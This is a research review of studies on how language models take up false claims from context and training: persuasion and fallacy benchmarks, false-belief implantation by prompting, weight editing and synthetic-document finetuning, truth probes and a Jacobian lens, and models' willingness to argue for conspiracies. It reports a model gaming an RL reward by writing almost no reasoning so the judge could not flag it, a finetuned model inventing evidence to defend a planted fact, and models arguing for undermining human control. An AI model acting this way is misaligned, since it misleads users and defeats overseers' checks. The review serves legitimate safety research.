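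Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, had four models use eleven strategies from psychology to argue for false facts, such as that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris (he worked in Munich). Each model then read its own arguments, and the table shows how often it gave the false answer afterwards. The figures for GPT-4o are approximate because they are averages over four groups of facts.

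| Strategy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Falcon-3-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No particular strategy | 29% | 44% | 68% | 19% |
| Fluency (easy to read) | 41% | 53% | 76% | 30% |
| Repetition | 26% | 55% | 73% | 23% |
| Scarcity | 42% | 46% | 69% | 23% |
| Authority | 33% | 42% | 61% | 21% |
| Flattery | 21% | 34% | 66% | 8% |

Fluency ranked first or second for every model, although it is not evidence that a claim is true. Authority, which would be evidence if it were real, helped slightly with two models and had the opposite effect with the other two. In one of GPT-4o's arguments, the writer poses as a scholar of European cultural history and cites a journal article about Roth's time in Paris, neither of which the listener could check.

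Each model was both persuader and target, so these figures mix its ability to persuade with its ability to resist persuasion. Flattery may have failed because models resist it, or because they write it badly and use their words on compliments instead of the claim. The models also gave the false answer noticeably less often when the researchers rephrased the question, so some may have learned a particular wording more than the claim itself.

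Ju and colleagues also trained the three open models to choose the most effective strategy for each claim. After training, Llama became more persuasive in all twelve conditions and Falcon in eleven, but Qwen became less persuasive in eight. Their report of gains under nearly all strategies is therefore true only of Llama and Falcon. The best strategy depends on the model and the subject.

The LoFa benchmark, introduced by Shen, Yuan and colleagues in *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026), tests how well models withstand logical fallacies. It pairs each of 1,952 questions used by Xu and colleagues with about ten fallacious arguments. The researchers first checked that a model knew the answer, then that it didn't accept the false claim when they simply stated it. If it passed both checks, they presented up to three rounds of argument and asked the question again after each. This order separates the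 effect of the argument from that of the bare claim, which many other studies don't do.

The table gives the share of questions on which a model held out through all three rounds, for one of the four question sets:

| Fallacy | Llama-3.1-405B | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivocation (using a word in two senses) | 19% | 65% | 92% |
| Straw man (distorting the opposing view) | 46% | 61% | 86% |
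| Appeal to authority | 81% | 39% | 74% |
| Circular reasoning | 89% | 77% | 97% |
| Red herring (changing the subject) | 90% | 85% | 97% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that models are weakest against fallacies that distract or distort. Their evidence comes mainly from equivocation and straw men, and mainly from the Llama models. But the larger models resisted red herrings, the clearest case of distraction, very well.

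GPT-4's weakness to appeals to authority varied greatly between question sets. On two of the other sets it resisted them in about 78% of cases, which was still its lowest score on each. Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 percentage points, but lowered its resistance to appeals to authority by about two points. A model can find a faulty step in an argument by reasoning, but it has no way to refute an invented expert unless it can look the expert up.

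The arguments also contained facts that another model had invented to support the false answer. A model that changed its answer may have responded to these invented facts instead of the fallacy. Comparing each fallacious argument with a plain list of its invented facts would separate the two effects. All the models in both studies are also old by current standards.

### Passages about something else

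In all these experiments, the text stated the false claim. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) asked whether a model becomes more willing to accept a claim after reading a passage that doesn't mention it. They paired each of nine false statements about wind energy with a true statement on a similar point. For example, they paired the false statement that turbines don't work in winter with the true one that ice can be a problem for turbines not prepared for it.

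For each pair, they had GPT-5.6 write eight passages of 150 to 200 words about everyday activities unconnected with wind energy. Five open models read a passage and then chose whether to accept or reject a statement. The researchers recorded the probability of each choice, averaged over six prompt formats and both orders of the options:

| Statements | Acceptance without a passage | Acceptance after a passage | Change |
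|---|---|---|---|
| False | 13.7% | 28.2% | +14.5 points |
| True | 88.6% | 88.8% | +0.2 points |

The true statements are the control, because if reading any passage simply made the models more inclined to choose "accept", acceptance of true statements should have risen too. Acceptance of false statements rose by 14.22 points more than acceptance of true ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 23. It rose in all five models, by between 8.5 points and 22.8 points (Mistral Small). The models still rejected the false statements most of the time.

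Acceptance of true statements, the control, could rise by only 11 points before reaching 100%, while acceptance of false ones could rise by 86. Comparing odds roughly corrects for this ceiling. The passages multiplied the odds of accepting a false statement by about 2.5. The same multiplication would raise acceptance of true statements by more than six points, from 88.6% to about 95%. The actual increase was 0.2 points, with a confidence interval whose upper limit was 5.5 points. The ceiling therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference between true and false statements, but this calculation uses averages over very different claims and models.

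A more serious problem is that the passages may provide weak evidence for the false statements. One of these statements is that the oil in wind-turbine gearboxes has to be changed every 500 hours. An accompanying passage never mentions turbines, but it describes a sawmill conveyor whose gearbox needs frequent, complete changes of lubricating fluid. A model that accepts the statement after reading this may be drawing an analogy between the two machines.

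If the other passages resemble this one, the experiment shows that models extend a pattern from one subject to another too readily. That would be useful to know, but it is a narrower finding than that unrelated text makes models more likely to accept false claims. The researchers could have distinguished between the two explanations by using passages with no such parallel. They included neutral texts in another experiment, but not in this one. Such a control matters because Ho and colleagues found that even meaningless text can affect what a model accepts.

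The set of false claims is also small. Acceptance rose for all nine, by 4 to 27 points, so one odd claim didn't produce the result. But all nine concern the same politically contested subject, and the effect may differ for claims about medicine or history.

### Being mentioned matters more than being praised

A second experiment from the same study had a clearer right answer. The models had to pick the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. In one case, a shopper needs a charger that supplies at least 65 watts. Charger A does so for 49 Australian dollars, while Charger B costs 44 but supplies only 60 watts. Before choosing, the models read customer reviews about things irrelevant to the requirements, such as packaging, labels or polite customer service.

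Reviews that praised the wrong product or criticised the right one raised the average probability of a wrong choice from 9.1% to 19.9%. Tone accounted for only a small part of this effect. Praising the wrong product raised the probability of choosing it by 19 percentage points, and criticising the same product raised it by 17. The reviews seem to have worked mainly by naming the product. If much of a false claim's effect comes from mentioning it at all, this may help explain why its tone often has inconsistent effects.

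Zheng and colleagues also tested decisions without a single right answer. In one, an arts centre must decide whether to try a new way of folding greeting cards on ten sets first or use it on all eighty. Before deciding, the model read a report describing either hidden failures or reliable results from new procedures in other workshops. Across eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, reports of failure lowered the share of less cautious choices by 25 percentage points on average, and favourable reports raised it by the same amount. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious option half the time with no report and almost never after reading about failures.

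These shifts are large but not clearly mistakes. Even a report from another industry that new procedures often fail only after many repetitions is some reason to begin with ten sets. The charger results are better evidence of error, although the researchers ran that test only on the five open models.

### Do reasoning and reminders help?

Extended thinking, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, did not reduce the effect of these reports. Zheng and colleagues compared Qwen3-32B with and without it on the greeting-card kind of decision. Favourable reports raised the share of less cautious choices by 31 points without thinking and by 55 points with it. Reports of failure lowered the share by 24 points without thinking and by 30 points with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

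The researchers read 48 of the model's reasoning texts, and in every one the model used the report to support its recommendation. In 25, it first acknowledged a limit to the evidence, such as that the report described a correlation and not a rule. In another, it wrongly assumed that the arts centre belonged to the same system as the organisations in the report. These texts don't prove what caused the choices, but they make it less likely that the model simply failed to notice how weak the evidence was.

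Reminders helped in part. The researchers added one sentence telling the five open models to evaluate external information critically. The table shows how often the models then chose the less cautious option:

| Prompt | No report | Reports of failure | Favourable reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reminder | 43% | 29% | 64% |
| With reminder | 34% | 25% | 57% |

With the reminder, the gap between no report and reports of failure shrank from 14 points to 9, a reduction of about 37%, though the change wasn't quite statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The effect of favourable reports didn't shrink at all. The gap narrowed because the reminder made the models more cautious when there was no report to evaluate, and that baseline fell further than the figure for reports of failure. Zheng and colleagues call this "pseudo-robustness". Anyone who measured only the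 gap would conclude that the models had become better at weighing evidence, when they had mostly become more cautious.

A different reminder to remain objective had a similarly limited effect on questions of preference. For example, models that read a Reddit user's opinion about buying or renting a home moved strongly towards that opinion. The reminder reduced the distance between models that had read opposing opinions by 15% to 20%.

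No one has tested extended thinking or these reminders on the false wind-energy statements. The best comparison is Omar and colleagues' study of invented diseases, where a one-line caution that details in the prompt might be wrong helped considerably. A general request to think critically gives a model less to act on than that specific caution, particularly when the passage contains no obvious error.

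Zheng and colleagues also delivered the workshop reports as the output of a software tool instead of a user's document, which marks them more clearly as outside material. In four of the five open models, the reports still shifted choices in the expected direction, though often less strongly. Mistral instead became less cautious after reading about failures. The researchers propose, but haven't tested, a stricter separation in which one step gathers the relevant facts and their sources, and a fresh conversation makes the decision from those alone. This should exclude reviews of a charger's packaging, but it could let in a false statement about the charger's power, because that would look like a relevant fact.

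## Does the model believe the claim or only go along with it?

A model that repeats a false claim may believe it, or may be going along with the text while still representing the claim as false. One answer is rarely enough to tell which. On current evidence, models readily reason from a false claim in a prompt but usually give it up when asked what they actually believe. Measurements of their activations are harder to interpret and partly contradict each other.

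### Three ways to plant a false fact

To test belief depth, Slocum and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, believe 24 false facts, one at a time. They compared three methods:

- Prompting: Claude wrote 20 system prompts for each fact, all as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective one.
- Direct editing: a program named AlphaEdit finds weights that link a subject to an answer, such as cakes to 350°F, and changes them so that they produce a different answer.
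- Synthetic document finetuning: the researchers trained the model on 40,000 generated documents that treated the fact as true (about 20 million tokens), mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The prompts were an unusually strong kind of supplied text. They drew on a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact was true. The table shows the broad pattern of results:

| Test | Prompting | Direct editing | Document finetuning |
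|---|---|---|---|
| Use in distant reasoning | Mostly passed | Mostly failed | Mostly passed |
| Survival under scrutiny and debate | Mostly failed | Mostly failed | Passed, except on some of the least plausible facts |
| Standard truth probe | Passed, except on the least plausible facts | Did poorly | Passed, except on the least plausible facts |
| Stricter truth probe | Failed | Failed | Passed for all events after the training data ended and three of five earlier events |

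The reasoning test used tasks that depended on the false fact without stating it. One such fact was "Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring", an invented psychological effect that supposedly draws traders towards certain prices. When the researchers asked a prompted Llama to repair a trading program, it proposed building the effect into the software and studying the work of its supposed discoverer. The prompted model's choices were hard to tell apart from the finetuned model's.

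The scores for events after the training data ended call for some caution. The true events, such as the fall of Syria's Assad government, were surprising, so even the unmodified model tended to favour the false versions. It also declined to answer about half of the open-ended questions about these events, and the researchers left refusals out of the scores.

Prompted and finetuned models differed much more clearly under scrutiny. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. The researchers gave the models the false claim that it had passed by 52% to 48%, either in a prompt or through finetuning. They then told each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer according to what it believed. The prompted model correctly said that the amendment had failed, while the finetuned model said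 that it had passed. In another test, the researchers asked the prompted model to find the error in its own earlier answer, and it replied that 59% had voted against the amendment, so it had still had access to the true result.

However, a model that gives up a claim doesn't always return to the truth. In one four-turn debate about Kansas, the prompted model finally conceded that its account was "problematic" but never gave the real result.

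The scrutiny test also puts prompting at a disadvantage compared with finetuning. A prompted claim exists only in the context, so a model told to set aside what it was taught can disregard that text. The model has much less in its context to disregard when the claim was finetuned into its weights. Some of the difference between the methods may therefore reflect where the claim is stored rather than how firmly the model holds it.

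Supplied documents overturned finetuned beliefs better than arguments did, so a belief that survives four turns of debate can still give way to a single document. In one experiment, when a simulated search tool returned a detailed description of the true facts, the finetuned models gave the false version much less often. The researchers also gave an unmodified Llama model search results that supported the false version. For most kinds of fact, it moved towards the false version about as far as the finetuned models had moved towards the truth. Of the sources they tried, search results had the strongest effect, followed by users' messages and then system prompts.

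None of the researchers' ways of extending Qwen3-32B's reasoning consistently weakened its belief in the false facts. They finetuned the model, which can reason before it answers, on six of these facts and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It changed its position partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. The researchers suggest that developers may not have trained models to question what they already believe.

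### What the truth probes found

The standard probe is a formula that converts a model's activations into a truth score:

truth score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations at the end of a statement, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Slocum and colleagues trained the probe on 200 true and false statements that assigned things to categories, such as a Colombian airline to "company". They then applied it to statements of each planted claim and its true version. A planted claim passed if the probe classified it as true and the true version as false.

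Prompted claims usually passed, which is some evidence against the simple view that a prompted model "knows" the claim is false. The researchers conclude that prompting leaves a claim distinct from real knowledge, but this conclusion depends on a stricter test with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in it, added 20 facts they hadn't planted, and searched for any single direction in the activations that separated true from false. To make sure the direction wasn't specific to one subject, they trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one.

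This probe detected most of the false facts, but that doesn't prove the model disbelieves them. When the researchers examined what one such probe relied on, they found the usual features linked to true and false statements. They also found two unexpected kinds, one linked to hypothetical scenarios and the other to things being normal or conventional. The generated documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages did. The probe may therefore have detected the style of the training documents as well as their falsity.

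The researchers also applied the standard probe while telling the model to scrutinise its beliefs. Scores fell more for prompted claims than for finetuned ones. The model can evidently represent a prompted claim as true under one instruction and less true under another, which fits the earlier finding that such representations can shift within a conversation.

### Does a premise survive several steps of reasoning?

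A model that adopts a claim should be able to combine it with other things it knows. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, give the example of asking where the Eiffel Tower would stand if Paris were in Italy. The model has to set aside one stored fact (Paris is in France) while using another (the tower is in Paris).

They tested GPT-4o and the reasoning version of GPT-5 on yes-or-no questions about causes. Each prompt told the model to assume that one event causes another, then asked whether some event would cause a further one. Guessing would score 50%. These are the results without extra training:

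| Supplied premise | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with stored knowledge | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90% to 100% |
| Adds something new | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve Timmy's health? | 60% to 75% |
| Contradicts stored knowledge | Heavy rain expands deserts. Does it promote cactus growth? | About 50% |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does heavy rain cause flooding? | High, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

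These results are compatible with Jeripity Venkata's, in which GPT-5.5 gave the false answer after one sentence 98% of the time. In that experiment the model only had to repeat an answer stated in the text, while here it had to work out something the premise didn't state. A model can apparently accept a false sentence as an answer and still fail to work out what follows from it.

Some of the questions are also debatable. A model could accept that rain expands deserts and still deny that heavy rain is good for cacti, since cacti rot in wet soil. Its "no" would be scored as a failure to use the premise, even though the model had used it and disagreed about the next step. The low scores for contradicting premises therefore probably overstate the problem, but accuracy alone is not enough to tell by how much.

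Slocum and colleagues' prompted models did much better at applying a false fact to distantly related estimates, perhaps because their prompts were longer. A description of a whole false world already contains many of the fact's consequences, so the model has fewer steps to work out alone. A hoax with invented background may also affect more of a model's reasoning than a false sentence alone, though neither experiment tests this directly.

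To see how the skill develops, Yamin and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on an artificial network of facts, then finetuned them on questions with hypothetical premises. The models soon learned the shortcut of repeating the name in the premise. This gives the right answer to the Eiffel Tower question, because "Italy" is in the premise, but the wrong one when the premise is irrelevant, such as a premise that New York is in Canada in a question about the Eiffel Tower. The models never did well on irrelevant premises, although these made up a third of the finetuning examples.

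A model can answer a two-step question correctly by copying, so a good test of belief depth also needs questions whose answers the premise doesn't change. Models do seem able to learn to reason from hypothetical premises. When the researchers included such premises from the start of training, accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest kind of question.

### Training a model to believe its prompt

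Synthetic document finetuning needs a new training run for every set of false facts. This is inconvenient for safety researchers, who may want to see how a model behaves when it believes, for example, that nobody is testing it. Sutradhar and Roger therefore tried to train one model to believe any fact placed in a labelled field of its system prompt.

Their main measure is the belief rate:

belief rate = responses that act on the fact and never cite the prompt ÷ all responses

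A judge model reads the whole response, including the reasoning before the answer. Suppose the field states that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. A model that plans a mountain itinerary for visitors to the Canadian capital counts as believing this unless it mentions anywhere in its reasoning or answer that the information came from the prompt.

The unmodified Qwen3-8B often acted on the false facts, but its belief rate on the main tests was near zero because it almost always gave the prompt as its source. In the smaller test from the first section, however, about a quarter of the responses that followed the false statement left out the source. How often a model names its source evidently depends on the question.

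The judge's decisions were also sometimes debatable. In one published example, the prompt stated that Mark Zuckerberg invented the programming language Python in 2015. The user asked how many years after Facebook this was "based on this account", and the model's reasoning included the words "as per the given account". The judge still counted the response as belief without attribution.

The training method resembles synthetic document finetuning, but each document follows a system prompt with a field that contains the false fact. The model learns to write documents that treat this fact as true. After training on thousands of facts, it can learn a general rule to write as though whatever is in the field were true. The researchers also included ordinary questions with an empty field or an irrelevant fact. When they left these out, the model often asserted false facts even when the field was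 empty.

They then tested the model on facts that it hadn't seen in training. On simple questions, the belief rate rose with the number of training facts:

| Training facts | Belief rate on unseen facts |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 |

Most of the increase came with the first 100 training facts, and each tenfold increase after that added about ten percentage points. This suggests the model quickly learned the general rule and then became better at applying it. The unseen facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made the task easier. On false claims from two public datasets, the belief rate was only about 0.16 after 100 training facts and 0.6 after 4,000.

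### How the kind of fact matters

Sutradhar and Roger used the same four kinds of false fact as Slocum and colleagues. Egregious facts contradict basic knowledge, while subtle ones contradict only specialist knowledge. The other two kinds are altered events from before the training data ended and invented events from after it.

On questions about a consequence of the fact or a rough estimate, the trained model did nearly as well on the first three kinds of fact as a model finetuned on that one fact. It did worse than the finetuned model on events after its training data ended, because it more often cited the prompt as its source. On practical tasks such as fixing code, it cited the prompt much more often than the finetuned models did for every kind of fact.

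When the researchers rewrote the facts as news articles or policy documents, the trained Qwen3-8B's belief rate fell from 0.77 to about 0.4 because the model cited the longer texts more often. In real use, assistants usually encounter false claims in documents, so a test with bare sentences may underestimate how often a model cites its source.

Larger models may also be better at acting on a claim without believing it. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B in the same way, and it acted on about 90% of unseen facts, but its belief rate without attribution never rose above 0.2. They describe most of its apparent belief as following the field. This is only one larger model, but the result suggests that the findings for Qwen3-8B may not apply to the leading models.

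### Belief under push-back

The researchers tested how firmly the model held a false claim by counting the conversations in which it asserted the claim at the start and again after two objections. They ran four conversations on each of 80 claims. The original Qwen3-8B asserted the claim both times in about two of the 320 conversations (0.6%). After training on documents, it did so in 47%.

That is a large increase, but models finetuned on a single false claim held it even more often. The trained model was weakest on egregiously false claims and on claims about events after its training data ended. It also did worse than the finetuned models when a question presupposed the true fact, for example by asking about ferries in New York given that the city is on the Atlantic coast.

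Some trained models defended a planted fact by inventing evidence. One OLMo model was given the false fact that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When it had to explain why Apple's own history page gives Cupertino and 1976, it replied that a rebranding in 2006 had caused the confusion. This shows that the model can defend a claim against contradiction, but a model committed to playing a role might give the same answer.

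### The Jacobian lens, step by step

Behaviour alone can't settle whether the model believes the fact, so Sutradhar and Roger also examined its activations with a Jacobian lens. The lens estimates which words a model's middle layers are pointing towards, whether or not the model ever writes them. It works as follows:

1. Record the activations h at a middle layer as the model reads or writes.
2. Multiply them by a matrix J, which approximates how a change at that layer would alter the activations at the final layer. The researchers estimated one such matrix for each layer from 24 short texts.
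3. Convert the result into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, using the model's own final step:

   token scores = U × norm(J × h)

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, and U is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final activations into word scores. The measure is how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens are on a list of words about falsity, averaged over facts and over layers 16 to 28 of the model's 36. The list has 15 English words, such as "wrong" and "mistaken", and 35 Chinese ones, because the lens often produces Chinese words for Qwen models.

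If a model has just read something it represents as false, words such as "wrong" should rank high. These are the average counts at the end of the field, before the model has written anything:

| Model | Fact in the prompt | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | False | 0.534 |
| Original Qwen3-8B | True | 0.007 |
| Finetuned on one false fact | That same fact | 0.006 |
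| Finetuned on one false fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe its prompt | False | 0.013 |
| Trained to believe its prompt | True | 0.010 |

The original model clearly distinguished false facts from true ones, even though it often acted on the false ones. This is the most direct evidence that an ordinary model can go along with a claim while representing it as false. After training, this distinction almost disappeared. It stayed very small even with a new lens fitted to each trained model, so an outdated lens doesn't explain the result.

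A low count is weaker evidence that the model believes the claim than a high count is that it disbelieves it. A model writing a fantasy novel might not produce the word "false" every time it mentions a dragon, even if it doesn't believe dragons exist. Applying the lens to a model told to pretend the claim is true would be a useful control.

The training also affected how the model treated false statements outside the field. When they appeared elsewhere in the system prompt, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. The model seems to have become less inclined to mark any false statement in its system prompt as false. In a separate test, the original model assigned invented things, such as a mineral named "orrenite", an average probability of 0.8% of being real. The average was 11.6% for the trained model and 34.3% for models finetuned on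 a single false fact. Training a model to believe one falsehood can therefore make it more receptive to novel claims in general.

### Why rewarding belief makes it harder to measure

The trained model still sometimes attributed claims to "the provided facts." To stop this, Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's responses and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring ones more common. A response scored 1 if it acted on the false fact without citing the prompt, and 0 otherwise.

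This reward is nearly the same as the belief rate. A model can raise both by believing the fact or by learning not to mention where the fact came from. The same belief rate is therefore weaker evidence of belief after this training than before it.

The researchers' failed attempts show how easily this goes wrong. In one run, the model came to write almost no reasoning, so the judge had very little to flag, and the belief rate reached 100%. With an earlier version of the reward, which gave some credit for indirect references to the prompt, the model acted on the fact 95% of the time, but on direct questions it still cited the prompt in 78% to 93% of those responses. With another version, the researchers checked the rewarded responses and found that 17% weren't real cases of belief.

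In the final version, reinforcement learning raised the share of facts the model maintained under push-back from 47% to 55%. The gain is modest, but it is better evidence of belief than the belief rate because push-back wasn't part of the reward. The lens wasn't part of the reward either, but its count was already close to zero before this stage, so it couldn't show whether the model had come to believe the facts more deeply or had only stopped naming its source.

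The lens did become more useful for predicting behaviour after reinforcement learning. Facts with more falsity words were then less likely to survive push-back (a correlation of −0.37), whereas there had been no relationship before (0.03). A near-zero count of falsity words evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will defend a fact.

### The case that models are role-playing

A model may treat a supplied claim as part of a role, answering as someone would in a world where the claim is true and stopping when the conversation calls for something else. The original Qwen3-8B's attributions and its use of words marking a claim as false fit this interpretation, as does the prompted Llama's quick return to the real result in Kansas. The work on context heads and memory heads is also compatible with it, because the true answer often remains available while a model copies a false one.

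*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines four measures that earlier researchers had used to show that document finetuning creates beliefs. Its author told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend that a false claim was true, such as that honey spoils quickly, and the model scored 100% on all four. It still scored nearly 100% when also told that it had recently been finetuned on something false. These measures therefore can't distinguish belief from pretence.

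Slocum and colleagues' later tests are somewhat better at distinguishing pretence from belief. They used the same instruction to pretend, and the model again did well on direct questions but poorly when they told it to scrutinise its reasoning. In the scrutiny prompt, they asked what the model "actually" believed, which may be why it worked when the simpler message in the post hadn't.

Another way to test whether a model is pretending is to raise the stakes, since a pretending model may stop if the claim would hurt someone. When Slocum and colleagues tried this, a pretending model gave up subtle false facts and false recent events much more often than a finetuned one did. The LessWrong post describes a less successful attempt with the claim that bleach is a good sports drink. The pretending model endorsed it to users only 20% of the time, and the finetuned model did so even less, perhaps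 because its training hadn't worked well. A refusal suggests that a model is pretending, but a harmful answer doesn't prove that it believes the claim, because the post also found that the reasoning model R1 would give harmful answers while noting that the situation was fictional.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-8B play historical figures such as Charles Darwin. They then tested the models on false claims the figure would have believed, such as that light travels through an "aether". A system prompt was enough to make Llama identify as the character every time, but they report that its internal representation of truth changed little.

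They also compared several kinds of training. The table gives results for the larger model. The probe scale runs from 0 for typical false statements to 1 for typical true ones:

| Training | Rise on the probe scale | Claim defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the character answering questions | 0.05 | 14% |
| Deeper training in the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% |
| Narrow training that makes a model broadly harmful | 0.28 | 56% |

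The last row concerns different false claims, such as denials of historical atrocities, so it isn't a direct comparison. Even so, deeper character training produced firm defence of a claim with less than half the internal change that harmful training did. Firm defence therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents the claim as true.

Sturgeon and colleagues found little internal change from prompts, while Slocum and colleagues found that prompted claims usually passed a standard probe in the same model. This difference may come from the prompts, since Slocum and colleagues argued for the specific claim in their prompts, whereas a prompt about Darwin only implies what he thought about aether. If so, stating a claim in the context affects how the model represents it, even if giving the model a character to play mostly doesn't.

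Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes. A model that contradicts its answer from another conversation may therefore be answering honestly both times, rather than playing a role. They suggest placing a model in several closely related situations and checking whether its behaviour fits a consistent belief. Even then, they expect it to be hard to determine what the model believes, and the question may have no answer for current models.

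The internal evidence also comes from fairly small open models. The Jacobian lens results and the stricter probe results each come from a model with 8 billion parameters, and the largest model in any of these probe experiments has 70 billion. Sutradhar and Roger expect false beliefs to be harder to install in more capable models, which have more knowledge and are better at detecting conflicts. Slocum and colleagues found that document finetuning worked as well or better in larger models, but they measured this by the models' behaviour. Nobody has shown how the leading commercial models represent a false claim they have just read.

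### When the distinction matters to a user

Whether the model believes the claim or only goes along with it may matter little to someone who sees only the answer. A trading program built around an invented effect loses money either way. Slocum and colleagues found that both prompting and document finetuning succeeded on distant reasoning, the test closest to everyday work. A user who only copies the answer could not tell the two apart.

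Attribution is the main exception, because it lets the user see where a claim came from. The original Qwen3-8B usually named the source, but the belief measure counts a mention of the source anywhere in the response, including in the reasoning. Many assistants hide or shorten their reasoning, so a user may see the claim stated as fact even when the model named the source in its reasoning. The published rates don't separate attributions in the final answer from those in the reasoning.

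The distinction also matters when a user tries to correct a false answer. If the model was only going along with a claim that contradicts what it knows, asking for its own knowledge will often recover the truth, as it did for Claude on famous facts in Jeripity Venkata's study. Repeatedly doubting the answer is less reliable, since it can also push a model away from a correct one. If the model learned the false claim in training, asking it to reconsider is much less likely to help than supplying a reliable document.

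A second question helps the user less when the claim is new, because the model has no stored answer to return to, whether or not it is playing a role. At most, the user learns that the model got the claim only from the text, and then has to check the source.

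## How persuasive is what a model writes for a false claim?

A false claim in a model's context matters more if the model's writing then convinces people of it. That depends on whether the model will argue for the claim, whether its text keeps the reasoning of the supplied text, and whether readers believe the result. Researchers have tested each of these separately, but mostly with claims already in circulation, such as well-known conspiracy theories, and usually by telling the model to argue for them. There is much less evidence about how people respond when a model picks up a false claim from a web page and repeats it in an ordinary answer.

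### Will a model argue for the claim?

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), which measures how often models try to persuade people, whether or not they succeed. It contains 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and plainly harmful acts. Each test has four steps:

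1. A system prompt tells the model to persuade users of one statement.
2. GPT-4o plays a user who hardly believes the statement (0 to 20 on a scale of 100).
3. The two exchange messages for three rounds.
4. Another copy of GPT-4o judges whether each of the model's messages tries to change the user's mind. A separate check identifies refusals.

The model therefore gets only one sentence about the claim, plus the simulated user's objections. With just this text, most models argued for conspiracy theories almost every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused to argue for some of them.

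GPT-4o argued for 59 of the 100 plainly harmful acts, but refused every time a user asked for help with the same acts. OpenAI had evidently trained it more thoroughly to refuse direct help than to refuse to argue for such acts.

The judge agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 84% of messages. However, the labellers checked only four of the six categories and did not check conspiracy theories. The judge was also poor at grading how forcefully a message was argued, so APE can't distinguish a half-hearted argument from a forceful one.

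Some later models refuse a little more often. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 15% to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control, while their predecessors refused almost none. Gemini 3 Pro accepted nearly all requests, including those to argue for plainly harmful acts. Its acceptance rate for harmful acts fell from about 90% to 25% when it reasoned for longer, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 accepted almost none of these requests at any reasoning setting.

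In a small replication for a training course in early 2026, Mutalib Begmuratov gave 100 conspiracy statements to four open models, which argued for 85% to 100% of them.

A model that uses manipulative techniques more often isn't necessarily more persuasive. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India learn about a question of public policy, finance or health, either by reading information cards or by talking to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. In one version, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques, and in another they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative techniques didn't consistently predict its success. A high APE score therefore shows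 that a model is willing to argue, but its effect on people needs a separate test.

### Does the model keep the reasoning of the supplied text?

A conspiracy article supplies a way of reasoning as well as a claim. For example, it may treat every study that contradicts the theory as further proof of a cover-up. *CONSPIRED* (Bates, Glockner and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,974 excerpts from such articles, typically 80 to 120 words long, and labels them for six traits of such reasoning.

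They then took 50 excerpts and 50 false claims on similar subjects that fact-checkers had refuted. They told six models to rewrite each one "to sound more journalistic". On average, the models complied without resistance for 40.3% of the excerpts and 19.7% of the refuted claims. In other cases, the models called the text false or problematic but still engaged with its premise. GPT-4o completely rejected only 3 of the 50 excerpts.

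According to the paper's abstract, models mirror conspiratorial reasoning "even when successfully deflecting comparable fact-checked misinformation". The models deflected many of the refuted claims and complied more often with the conspiratorial excerpts. Because the quotation compares responses to these two kinds of input, it doesn't mean that a model rejected an excerpt but still reproduced its reasoning.

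The comparison is also uneven because a refuted claim is usually about a sentence long, while an excerpt is a whole paragraph, which gives an editor more to work with. The researchers also picked, for each claim, the most sensational of the five most similar excerpts. Either difference could have affected how often the models complied.

When GPT-4o rewrote the full collection, it rejected 10.3% of the excerpts. Rejection was significantly associated with only two traits, attributing evil motives to the conspirators and dismissing contrary evidence. The model seems to have responded to the most obvious signs of a conspiracy theory and missed the others.

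These results show that models will often polish a conspiratorial paragraph, but they don't show whether models adopt its reasoning, because a faithful rewrite is supposed to keep that reasoning. The labels also record only whether a model complied, not how much of the reasoning its rewrite kept. Researchers could test for adoption by having a model read an excerpt, asking it an open question about the subject, and checking its answer for the same six traits.

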